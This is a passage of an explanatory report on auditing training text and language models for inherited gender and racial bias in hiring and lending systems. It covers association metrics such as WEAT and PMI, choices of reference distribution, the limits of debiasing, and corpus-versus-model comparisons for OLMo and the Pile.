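# Auditing training data for inherited gender and racial bias in hiring and lending systems

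## How text-trained models enter hiring and lending decisions

Language models are computer programs trained on a very large body of text, called the training corpus, which comes mostly from web pages, books, news and forums. In this text, women are mentioned alongside nursing more often than alongside engineering, and some names appear with crime or wealth more often than other names do. A model learns these patterns along with grammar and facts. Employers now use language models to screen job applicants, and lenders use them to process parts of the loan file. Many countries forbid sex and race discrimination in hiring and lending, so auditors want to know whether skewed text leads to skewed decisions.

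Text-trained components come in two main kinds, those that represent text as numbers and those that generate text. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word, computed so that words with similar contexts get similar lists. An embedding model computes a list for a whole document, so that similar documents get similar lists. A generative language model, the kind behind chatbots, produces text piece by piece and can answer questions about a document in its input.

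### A job application

An applicant for an accounting job uploads a résumé. Software extracts the text, and a matching system compares it with the job description. An embedding model converts each document into a vector, and the system computes the cosine similarity between the two:

similarity(r, j) = (r · j) / (‖r‖ ‖j‖)

Here r is the résumé's vector and j is the job description's. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, and it falls as the angle between them widens. The system ranks applicants by this number and forwards those at the top.

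Commercial systems are mostly closed to outsiders, so it is hard to know how closely they follow this procedure. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated it with three embedding models, 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, keeping the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description. The similarity score measures how alike two texts are in the model's representation, not whether the applicant can do the job. The model encodes the name at the top of the résumé along with the rest of the text.

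Employers can also use a generative model for the same work. Their software puts the job description, the résumé and an instruction into one prompt, and the model returns a score, a ranking of several candidates or a short recommendation. The wording of the instruction can then change the result too.

Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary with the question asked. SHRM (2026), the American association of human resources professionals, found that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting, commonly for tasks such as résumé screening and matching. In a survey by Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools, nearly 80% of hiring managers reported some use of AI. But according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 19% of them said that AI screens out some candidates under rules that people set, and 6% that it can advance or reject candidates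 with limited human review. By the managers' own account, a person usually makes the final decision.

### A loan application

A loan application passes through far less text-trained machinery. Someone who wants a personal loan states an income, existing debts and an amount. The lender adds a record from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories. These numbers go into a scorecard, which in its classic form is a logistic regression:

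log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

In this formula, p is the predicted probability of default, each x is an input such as the share of income that goes to debt, and each b is a weight that the lender estimated from past loans. The lender approves the application if p falls below a chosen threshold. The lender did not use web pages or novels to estimate the weights, so an association between women and nursing in a training corpus cannot affect this calculation, although bias in the past loans still can.

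Numerical models of this general type still make most credit decisions. According to Cometa's *Fintech and traditional banks*, traditional banks use logistic regression and scorecards, while online lenders use decision trees and neural networks on transaction data. In 2025 the European Central Bank held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. None of them reported using generative AI for that purpose, and the reasons they gave were development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness (ECB, *AI workshops with banks 2025*, 2025). Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, add that the banks mainly relied on decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of splits on their data, but warn against generalising from so small a sample.

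Lenders use text-trained models for tasks around the scorecard. American banks use AI for routine work on a loan file, such as matching terms within loan documents, according to Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans*. If a model doing this kind of clerical work misreads the income on a payslip, the wrong number goes into the scorecard, and such errors could be more common for applicants whose documents look unusual.

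Some researchers want language models to do more in credit decisions. *LendNova* (2026) presents a system that applies a language model to the raw, jargon-heavy text of credit-bureau records, but describes the use of language models in credit risk prediction as limited so far. Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025) reviewed 60 papers on the subject in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk*, but much of the text studied consists of analyst reports and corporate disclosures, which concern companies more than households. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers, note in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that language models typically do worse than established methods on tables of numbers. They consider hybrids more likely, in which a language model turns free text into a feature for a conventional model. In such a hybrid, an association from the language model's training data could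 enter the scorecard as an ordinary-looking number.

It is uncertain how far lenders have already gone in using language models. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in March that banks were prioritizing document review and similar support for human judgment over autonomous decisions. Yet American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026) describes many banks as deploying autonomous AI agents in loan processing and underwriting. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of the financial firms surveyed were piloting or using AI for credit risk and underwriting. That figure covers all kinds of AI, so it is only an upper limit on the share using language models for these tasks. About two-thirds of the firms did not monitor their AI for bias.

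### The stages at which bias can enter or change

Web text passes through several organisations before it influences a hiring or lending decision. The model's developer assembles the training corpus and curates it by choosing, filtering, mixing or rewriting documents. Curation can do harm as well as good. For example, a filter that removes abusive pages may also remove pages in which the targets of the abuse write about themselves.

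Training on the corpus produces a base model, which mostly just continues text. The developer then trains it further on instructions and preferences to shape how it answers. This step, called post-training, can drastically change the model's decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann gave invented mortgage applications to Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and had it answer "A" for approval or "B" for denial. The base model approved every application regardless of credit risk, probably because the letter A is more common than B in its corpus. After post-training, the model approved more applications as credit scores rose. An auditor who tested only the base model would have learned almost nothing about the finished model's lending decisions.

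An employer or lender often buys a model already trained on text and may fine-tune it, which means training it further on the buyer's own résumés, past hires or loan files. Each past case has a label, the outcome the model learns to predict. If the label is "hired", the model learns the preferences of earlier recruiters. Data labeled "repaid" cover only people who received a loan. The buyer can reweight the cases, making some count more than others, without changing their content.

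The decision threshold then affects how much a small difference in scores matters. Suppose a certain kind of name lowers an applicant's similarity score by 0.01. This may not change who gets through if an employer interviews everyone above a low bar, but it may exclude many qualified people if the employer keeps only the top tenth of a large applicant pool, where scores are close together.

The human reviewer comes last and can correct a bad score or endorse it. Wilson and Caliskan point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over conflicting judgments from other sources, and add that reviewers have their own biases. In lending, the reviewer may be nearly absent. The banks in the ECB workshops often automated small retail loans, and for some of them the "human in the loop" only explained decisions to customers who asked.

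### Three meanings of "bias"

Writers on the subject use "bias" to mean three things. The first is an association in text, as when "engineer" appears near "he" more often than near "she" in a given corpus. The second is an association in a model, as when the vector for "engineer" lies closer to the vector for "he", or when the model tends to continue a sentence about an engineer with a male pronoun. The third is a decision gap, a difference between groups in callbacks, approvals, scores or prices. Researchers express either of the first two as an association score, a number for how much more strongly a text or model links one group than another with an occupation, trait or status. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a well-known example for word vectors.

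A gender or racial association in training text may not lead a model to treat groups differently. Curation may remove the documents that contain it, or the model's task, such as extracting a date, may not involve it. The association may also remain inside the model without affecting its answers. Tripathy and Buckmann found this last pattern in the post-trained Gemma 3. The model approved 27.27% of mortgage applications with typically white names and 27.13% of otherwise identical ones with typically Black names, although its internal representations of the two sets differed and the difference grew through most of its layers.

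The same association can lead to decision gaps in either direction. A model that links women with nursing might favour women for a nursing post and disfavour them for an engineering one, and post-training can overcorrect. Decision gaps can also arise without any text data, as when a lender fits a purely numerical scorecard to a history of unequal lending.

### How auditors detect and explain a decision gap

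American law has long distinguished two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. The federal rule on credit discrimination stopped recognising disparate impact on 21 July 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) notes that the doctrine still applies to home mortgages and under some state laws.

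The usual first measure of impact is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer selects 45% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.45, or 0.67. *Employee selection procedures*, a guide from the US Labor Department's office for federal contractors (OFCCP), calls this the "impact ratio". Under the four-fifths rule of thumb in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80, such as this employer's, as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from 1978 guidelines that the federal employment regulator is close to withdrawing, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

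The ratio of success rates can miss large differences in rejection rates when most people succeed. A lender that approves 99% of one group and 90% of another has a ratio of 0.91 and passes easily, though it turns down the second group ten times as often. A low ratio also does not show why the rates differ, since the groups may differ in experience, income or the jobs they apply for.

A paired-application test, or correspondence audit, compares decisions on applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name. Since nothing else differs, a consistent difference in outcome must come from the signal. Tripathy and Buckmann submitted 1,500 such pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma 3, and its answers differed within only 22 pairs. Twelve of those favoured the white name and ten the Black name, about the split expected by chance.

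Names are imperfect signals, however. Wilson and Caliskan gave every applicant the surname Williams, which Black and white Americans are about equally likely to have, and varied only the first name. To match the make-up of the American population, they chose white first names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text corpus as the names of Black men. A gap between the groups might therefore partly reflect how often a name appeared in the model's training data.

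A paired test can also miss bias that enters through proxies, which are permitted inputs, such as a neighbourhood or a hobby, that carry information about a protected characteristic. Wilson and Caliskan cite Amazon's recruiting tool, which marked down graduates of all-women's colleges, and note that locations and even word choice can reveal a person's group. Deleting names from résumés therefore does not hide sex or race from a system. Deleting every proxy is hardly possible either, because a college or a volunteer post is often also a real qualification. The two applications in a paired test differ only in the name, so they share the same college and address. A system can therefore pass the test and still produce a low selection-rate ratio among real applicants, whose colleges and addresses differ.

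Few auditors can inspect every stage. Some developers publish their training corpora, and anyone can count the words in them, but an employer or lender usually holds the task data, thresholds and outcomes and has little reason to share them. The evidence that is easiest to get is therefore the furthest removed from the decision about an applicant, and it is unclear how much an auditor can infer about that decision from the training text.

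## Measuring gender and racial associations in text

An auditor can measure associations in a training corpus by counting how often words for a group appear near words for an occupation or trait, or by training word vectors on the text and comparing them. Most of the well-known results come from vectors, but counts are easier to interpret and avoid some of the errors that vectors introduce.

### From co-occurrence to word vectors

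Both methods begin with co-occurrence, the appearance of two words close together. A program moves a window of, say, ten words through the corpus and counts every pair of words inside it. The counts form an enormous table with a row and a column for each word. In the row for "nurse", the counts are high under "hospital" and "patient" and, in much English text, under "she".

A word-vector algorithm compresses the table. For each word it finds a short list of numbers, often 300, such that multiplying the lists of two words roughly reproduces their entry in the table:

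M ≈ W Cᵀ

Here M is the table, each row of W is a word's vector, and each row of C is a second vector for the same word as context. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) explain in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that the two most common algorithms both implicitly factor a table this way. GloVe approximates the logarithms of the counts. Skip-gram, part of the word2vec software, learns to tell real word pairs from random ones, which amounts to compressing a table of how much more often than chance each pair occurs.

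Words that occur near the same other words get similar vectors, even if they never appear together. "Nurse" can end up near "she" partly because both words occur near "husband" or "caring". This helps with synonyms and rare words, but it also means that nobody can trace a similarity between two vectors back to particular sentences.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), modelled on the Implicit Association Test. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can, and psychologists interpret a faster response to a pairing as a sign of a mental link. WEAT uses the cosine similarity between word vectors instead of reaction time.

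The test needs four word lists. X and Y are the target words, such as technical and caring occupations. A and B are the attribute words, such as male and female terms. For a single word w, the association is a difference between two average cosines:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over b in B

A positive value means that w lies closer to the words in A. The test statistic adds up these values for each target list and subtracts:

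s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over y in Y

The statistic grows with the length of the lists, so researchers usually report an effect size instead:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y

The effect size ranges from −2 to 2. It measures how cleanly the two target lists separate and can be large even when every cosine difference is tiny.

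An example with invented two-dimensional vectors shows the arithmetic. Let "he" be (1, 0) and "she" be (0, 1), and let each be the only word in its attribute list. The target lists are X = {engineer, programmer} and Y = {nurse, librarian}.

| Word | Invented vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| programmer | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
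| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |
| librarian | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

The test statistic is (0.68 + 0.28) − (−0.68 + 0.00) = 1.64. The list averages are 0.48 and −0.34, a difference of 0.82. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four values, 0.50, gives an effect size of about 1.6.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the separation. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal lists in every possible way, and computes the statistic for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions whose statistic exceeds the original statistic. Four words allow only six divisions, and in the example none beats the original, so the formula gives a p-value of 0. This is weak evidence, because the original is one of the six and a random division would match it one time in six. With eight words in each list there are 12,870 divisions,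 so a low p-value is much stronger evidence.

### Results from a web corpus

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to ready-made GloVe vectors trained on about 840 billion words of web text from Common Crawl. They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies, which left little room to pick words that would give a striking result. To check the method, they tested the names of flowers and insects and found that the flower names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50.

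The gender test compared eight male names, such as John and Paul, with eight female names, such as Amy and Lisa. The male names lay closer to career words like "salary" and "executive", and the female names closer to family words like "home" and "wedding". The effect size was 1.81, close to the maximum. The race test compared 32 names typical of white Americans with 32 typical of Black Americans, and the white names lay closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41. People who took the career and family test online had an effect size of 0.72. This figure can't be used to show that the text is more biased than people, because it is based on variation between people, while WEAT effect sizes are based on variation between words.

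The team also tested names from a field experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interview. In the word vectors, the white-sounding names were again closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. In a draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) state that they assumed closeness to pleasant words to be the counterpart of an invitation. This result does not establish that the vectors predict employers' behaviour. The two studies show that the same groups of names differ on two measures, but neither tests whether one difference causes the other.

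Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly the word vectors for 50 occupations were associated with female terms, and compared the results with the percentage of women in each job in American labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90, so the vectors' associations between gender and work largely reflect who does which job. However, correlation ignores scale, so it cannot show whether the gender differences between jobs are larger or smaller in the text than in the workforce.

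In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that word vectors trained on Google News completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with "homemaker", and they proposed a way to remove such associations. In 2018 Nikhil Garg and colleagues applied vectors to a century of American text and found that the gender associations of occupations changed with women's share of those jobs. Jones, Amin and colleagues, in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, found that such associations weakened in English-language books between 1800 and 2000. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) still found gender stereotypes consistently across children's and adults' conversations, books, films and television. The age and type of the documents a developer chooses for a corpus can therefore affect its scores.

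### Counting words directly

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

It is zero if the words are independent and positive if they attract each other. To compare groups, an auditor computes the PMI of an occupation with female words and subtracts its PMI with male words. As Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, show, the difference simplifies to

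log [ p(occupation | female words) / p(occupation | male words) ]

In the Wikipedia corpus, the value for "nurse" was 1.32. The exponential of 1.32 is about 3.7, which means that "nurse" was about 3.7 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one. WEAT scores can't be interpreted this way.

The counts can also be used to estimate a margin of error. In an invented example, "nurse" appears 300 times among a million words near female terms and 150 times among two million words near male terms. The ratio of the two rates is 4, and its logarithm is 1.39. The standard error of the logarithm is approximately √(1/300 + 1/150) = 0.1, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 3.3 to 4.9. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats every occurrence as independent, and one article about a nurse may contain "she" thirty times.

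Caliskan and colleagues preferred word vectors partly because earlier pilot work had found much weaker results with raw co-occurrence. Valentini and colleagues found little difference between vectors and PMI, a count-based measure, when they compared gender scores with women's actual share of occupations. The correlations were 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe vectors and 0.69 for PMI. Counts are weaker for rare words because PMI registers only words that occur together, so an auditor has to compensate with longer lists of synonyms.

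Another direct measure is the co-occurrence score, which comes from a suite of model tests called *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, applied it to training text. For an occupation o and a group g, the score adds up the group's words in every text that mentions the occupation:

C(o, g) = sum, over all texts containing o, of the number of words for group g

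Dividing each group's score by the total gives shares, for example 30% female and 70% male. The auditor then measures how far the shares are from a reference distribution, meaning the shares that would count as unbiased. The usual measure is the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × sum over groups of |observed share − reference share|

With two groups, the distance is the gap between the observed and reference shares of women. If the observed share is 30% and the reference share is 50%, the distance is 0.20.

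### The choice of a reference distribution

The distance depends on the reference as much as on the text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses an even split, so a corpus passes if it mentions men and women equally often alongside each occupation. Labour statistics are an obvious alternative. A third reference is the share of female words among all gendered words in the corpus. PMI uses this reference implicitly, because it corrects for how common each group's words are. Most large corpora mention men more often than women. In Wikipedia word counts from *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023), eight common female words make up only about 25% of the combined total for those words and their male counterparts.

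The table below compares the same text with all three references. The shares for the text and the workforce are invented, and the 25% comes from the Wikipedia counts. A minus sign means the text has a smaller share of women than the reference.

| Occupation | Women in text | Women in workforce | Gap from even split | Gap from workforce | Gap from all gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 25% | 15% | −0.25 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
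| accountant | 30% | 58% | −0.20 | −0.28 | +0.05 |
| nurse | 70% | 88% | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.45 |

The text has too few female engineers compared with an even split, too many compared with the workforce, and a neutral share compared with its own average. The total variation distance doesn't show whether a share is above or below the reference, so a report that gives only the distance hides these reversals. Using an even split as the reference can also make a stereotype look like balance. If a corpus rarely mentions women, its share of women in a typically female job may fall to about half. This helps explain why healthcare support jobs scored almost zero in Thaler and colleagues' counts from Dolma, an open training corpus.

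Racial comparisons have the same problem. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) examines HolisticBias, a dataset for testing language models, in which 18.6% of the racial and ethnic terms refer to white people and the same share to Black people. The dataset has five such categories, so the share for Black people is slightly below an even 20% but well above their share of the American population, which the survey puts at 13.6%. Across all five categories, the total variation distance is 0.17 from an even split and 0.43 from the population. The survey uses an even split, a practical but hardly neutral baseline, for characteristics without reliable population figures.

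Comparing text with labour statistics shows whether it exaggerates existing segregation, but an auditor of a hiring system has good reason not to rely on that comparison alone. Text that matches the workforce still links engineering with men, and an employer is not allowed to reject a woman because most engineers are men. An even split is the better reference for finding associations that a model might carry into a decision. The PMI difference shows whether the link is particular to one occupation or reflects a general shortage of women in the text. Reporting the raw shares lets readers apply whichever reference they prefer.

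### Word lists and what names signal

All these measures depend on word lists that someone chose. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 lists from 18 influential papers and found that seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier work on bias. Some lists contained stereotypes, such as a list of female terms that included "nanny" and "socialite". When they measured how close several female lists lay to unpleasant words, the results were similar across lists in reviews of romance novels but varied widely in reviews of history books and biographies. An auditor who used only one list on the history reviews would not have known that another might give a different result.

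Very short word lists can produce almost any result. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "door" with "curtain" and found that "door" was more male when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had the maximum effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0. With one word in each target list, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the two words, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small that difference is. Two words can be split between the lists in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5.

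Some names used to represent racial groups barely distinguish them. Antoniak and Mimno found "Harris" and "Robinson" on both lists in a pair meant to represent Black and white surnames. Names that do distinguish race may also signal class, because naming habits vary with parents' income and education. This matters because the standard list of unpleasant words includes "poverty", "jail" and "divorce". A name may lie close to "poverty" because of hostility to Black people in the text, reporting on economic inequality, or the social class that the name suggests. WEAT cannot separate these explanations. Comparing Black and white names from families of similar education would help, as would rerunning the test without the words about social circumstances.

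Nearly all lists of gendered words contain only male and female terms. Thaler and colleagues acknowledge that gender is a spectrum but say that their method needs clear-cut words. Adding "they" to a list would not solve this, because the word usually refers to several people. Scores based on these lists are therefore of almost no use for judging how a corpus portrays non-binary people.

### Word frequency

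Frequency is a more serious problem for vectors, because it can create an association where the text has none. Valentini and colleagues showed this by randomly shuffling all the words in Wikipedia. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so a sound measure should have found no association. Scores based on GloVe and skip-gram still showed frequent words as male, with large effect sizes. PMI showed only a slight male lean, about the same at every frequency.

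The cosine is part of the cause. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that frequent words have longer vectors and that the cosine divides by length. If "door" is tied equally to "he" and "she" in the text but "he" is more common, the two cosines differ, and WEAT shows a gender association for "door". The researchers also found that skip-gram leaves the gender association of most words about as strong as in the corpus but amplifies it for stereotyped words such as "nurse". A vector score can therefore overstate the association in the text for the occupations that interest an auditor.

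Name frequency can badly distort WEAT scores for race. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, computed WEAT scores from 1.12 billion tweets in 214 American metropolitan areas, using the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from Caliskan and colleagues. Areas with higher anti-Black scores also had more implicit bias in psychological tests, with a correlation of 0.23. But once the researchers controlled for how often Black names appeared in each area's tweets, the relationship shrank to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to pleasant words being generally more common than unpleasant ones, and to word vectors tending to group rare words together. Rare names therefore end up closer to unpleasant words, whatever people write about their bearers, so the WEAT scores in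 this study mostly reflected how few Black people lived in an area.

This weakens the two main results of Caliskan and colleagues to different degrees. The link between gender and occupation also appears in PMI, which is largely free of the frequency problem, so it is very likely a real feature of the text. The link between Black names and unpleasantness is less certain. The study of tweets gives auditors reason to check how common the names are before relying on the score from Common Crawl, though it does not prove that the score is an artefact. Auditors can match the lists for frequency, or shuffle the corpus, retrain the vectors and see how much of the score remains.

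### Bias that remains in "debiased" vectors

A low score can mislead as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues had defined the gender bias of a word as its projection on the difference between two vectors:

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

The remedy was to subtract the gender component from the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition, leaving words like "mother" and "king" unchanged. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", and the measured bias was zero.

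Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender association remained in word vectors after treatment to remove it. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original vectors and had an algorithm sort the treated vectors into two clusters, without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original gender lean with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before treatment. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 treated words, and it predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy. A different method, which tries to keep gender out of most of the vector during training, hid the words' gender lean little better in the clustering test and less well in the classifier test, where accuracy was 97%.

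Debiasing word embeddings changes each word's relation to "he" and "she" but barely changes its relation to other words. "Nurse" still lies near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so stereotypically female words stay grouped together. WEAT could still detect this. When Gonen and Goldberg ran it with first names instead of pronouns, the link between female names and family words remained highly significant. An auditor should therefore be wary when a developer reports a score of zero on the same measure the developer set out to reduce.

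In hiring, these remaining clusters act as proxies for gender. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a classifier trained on biased hiring records could learn to prefer words typical of men's résumés, even if the résumés contained no pronouns. They did not build such a classifier, but their experiment shows that the vectors still contain the information it would need.

### From an association score to a decision

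An association score describes a pattern in text. It cannot show that anyone was harmed, because it involves no applicant, vacancy or decision threshold. Whether the pattern matters depends on how a system uses the words.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe a deliberately crude program that rates film reviews by adding up how close each word lies to pleasant or unpleasant words. If white names lie closer to pleasant words than Black names do, replacing a Black actor's name with a white actor's name raises the rating of an otherwise identical review. The association directly affects the rating because the program uses the same similarities that WEAT measures.

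In a résumé screener that compares whole documents, the name is one word among hundreds, so how pleasant it seems may hardly affect the result. In the review of methods in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) note that scores from a model's internal representations do not always correlate with bias in the tasks it performs. They add that vector tests are hard to apply to large commercial models because outsiders usually cannot see the models' internal vectors.

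## Comparing open training corpora with the models trained on them

An association score for a corpus is more useful when an auditor can compare it with the behaviour of a model trained on that corpus. Outsiders cannot do this for most commercial models, because developers keep their training data secret. Many downloadable models, such as Gemma 3, also come without their corpus. An auditor could count words in a substitute such as Common Crawl, but developers filter and mix web text in different ways, so the counts might fail to match the model's behaviour because the model learned from other documents.

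A few research models avoid this problem. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, publishes the OLMo models with their training corpora, their post-training data and copies of each model saved at different stages. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool searches the training data for word sequences that appear in a model's output. It can work with any model whose training data the user can access. The OLMo models that researchers have compared with their training data are much smaller than the best commercial models, so the results may not apply to the systems that employers buy.

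### Gender and occupation in Dolma and OLMo

Thaler and colleagues completed the first half of such a comparison with their counts from the Dolma corpus. They retrieved 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and looked for sentences that contained both the occupation and a gendered word, such as "she" or "uncle". They discarded texts with words for both genders or for neither.

For the second half, they used OLMo 7B, a base model trained on 2.46 trillion words and word pieces from Dolma, and two post-trained versions of it. Each model responded to 23 prompts per occupation, 50 times under each of four settings that control how randomly it picks words. This design produces about a million texts per model, or three million in all. (The paper gives a total of over 16 million, which does not fit these numbers.)

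Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words in Dolma. Most were care, housework and support roles, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women's share was on average 8.5 percentage points lower in the base model's texts than in the corpus, and it was lower in all 22 occupational sectors except cleaning. The correlation between corpus and model across occupations was strong for every type of prompt and every setting.

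The base model mainly exaggerated the corpus's general shortage of women. It is less clear that it also exaggerated the division between men's and women's jobs. Women's share fell by 12.6 points among healthcare practitioners but by only 7.1 points in architecture and engineering, although it had less room to fall there.

The post-trained models matched the corpus less closely. OLMo 7B SFT was trained further on example instructions and answers, and OLMo 7B Instruct was then also trained on preferences between answers. Compared with the corpus, women's share was 10.5 percentage points higher for OLMo 7B SFT and 27.1 points higher for OLMo 7B Instruct, which made women the majority in most occupations. The correlation with the corpus dropped to moderate or low.

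Thaler and colleagues also computed a stereotype score, the total variation distance from an even split, averaged over occupations. The table gives this score for four sectors and overall, with the change in women's share compared with Dolma, in percentage points, in brackets. The scores are based on counts of gendered words and the changes on counts of whole texts, so the two do not match exactly.

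| Sector | Dolma | OLMo 7B (base) | OLMo 7B SFT | OLMo 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 (−7) | 0.28 (+5) | 0.23 (+10) |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.31 | 0.38 (−7) | 0.01 (+21) | 0.20 (+51) |
| Protective service | 0.29 | 0.38 (−10) | 0.19 (+4) | 0.00 (+27) |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 (−2) | 0.25 (+10) | 0.37 (+34) |
| Average of all occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 (−9) | 0.21 (+11) | 0.25 (+27) |

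Dolma and the Instruct model have the same average score, 0.25, but Dolma has too few women compared with an even split and the model's texts have too many. The score of 0.00 for protective service is also misleading, because a general shift towards women cancelled a male stereotype of police officers and firefighters. The same shift moved healthcare support, which was balanced in the corpus, far towards women.

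Post-training changed the order of occupations less than the overall share of women. Manual jobs still had the lowest share of women afterward. But the share shifted unevenly, by 52 points for the life and social sciences and only 7 for installation and repair. This unevenness lowers the correlation, because a model that added the same number of points to every occupation would still correlate perfectly with its corpus. An auditor therefore needs to look at both the correlation and the average shift.

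Thaler and colleagues conclude in their abstract that models amplify the biases in their training data regardless of prompts and settings. This describes the base model well, since it worsened the corpus's shortage of women, but not the post-trained models, which reversed that shortage while keeping some of the corpus's stereotypes. The term "amplification" is also confusing because the researchers' formula counts any rise in women's share as amplification, so the base model has a negative score.

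The base model is also harder to compare with the other two because it received different prompts. It continued sentence openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber", while the post-trained models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber", which may be more likely to elicit a name and a pronoun. Within each model, the choice of prompt and setting explained less than 3% of the variation in gender, but this does not measure the effect of the difference between the two sets of prompts. Part of the 36-point gap between the base and Instruct models could therefore come from the wording. The two post-trained models received the same prompts, so the 17-point gap between them is better evidence that training on preferences increased the share of women.

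### A newer OLMo model

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found the same shift towards women after post-training in OLMo 3. The researchers prompted four successive versions of the model to write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender. The first version was the base model, and the other three followed successive stages of post-training on example answers, preferences, and tasks whose answers a program can check.

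The researchers reported the results as odds ratios, where the odds of a female character are p / (1 − p) and p is the share of narratives about women. The odds were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model wrote about women in half of its narratives for an occupation, an odds ratio of 3.14 would mean a share of about 76% after the third stage. The base model again had a different kind of prompt from the later versions. Those three versions shared their prompts, but the confidence intervals for their odds ratios overlap widely, so the increases between stages are less certain than the overall direction.

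The base model OLMo 7B wrote about women less often than their share of the workforce would suggest, while the base version of OLMo 3 wrote about them more often than their share for nearly all of the 84 occupations considered. The studies used different prompts and classified gender differently, and Gadhia and colleagues did not measure OLMo 3's training corpus. It is therefore unclear whether the newer corpus mentions women more often or the change has another cause.

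In the 2.1 million examples used in the first stage of post-training, female words were 7.7% more common than male words overall, but most mentions of the 15 occupations were linked with men. Neither figure explains the size of the shift, and an auditor relying on the occupation counts would have wrongly predicted fewer women after training. Access to the right data is of little help if the auditor doesn't count the features that change the model.

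### Race and disease in the Pile

Evidence on race comes mainly from medicine. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial and ethnic groups and three gender groups in the Pile, an open corpus of 825 gigabytes. They then tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of base models trained only on the Pile. For each disease, they ranked the groups by the probability that a model assigned to sentences of the form "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". For 15 diseases, they could also rank the groups by actual prevalence in the United States.

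To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

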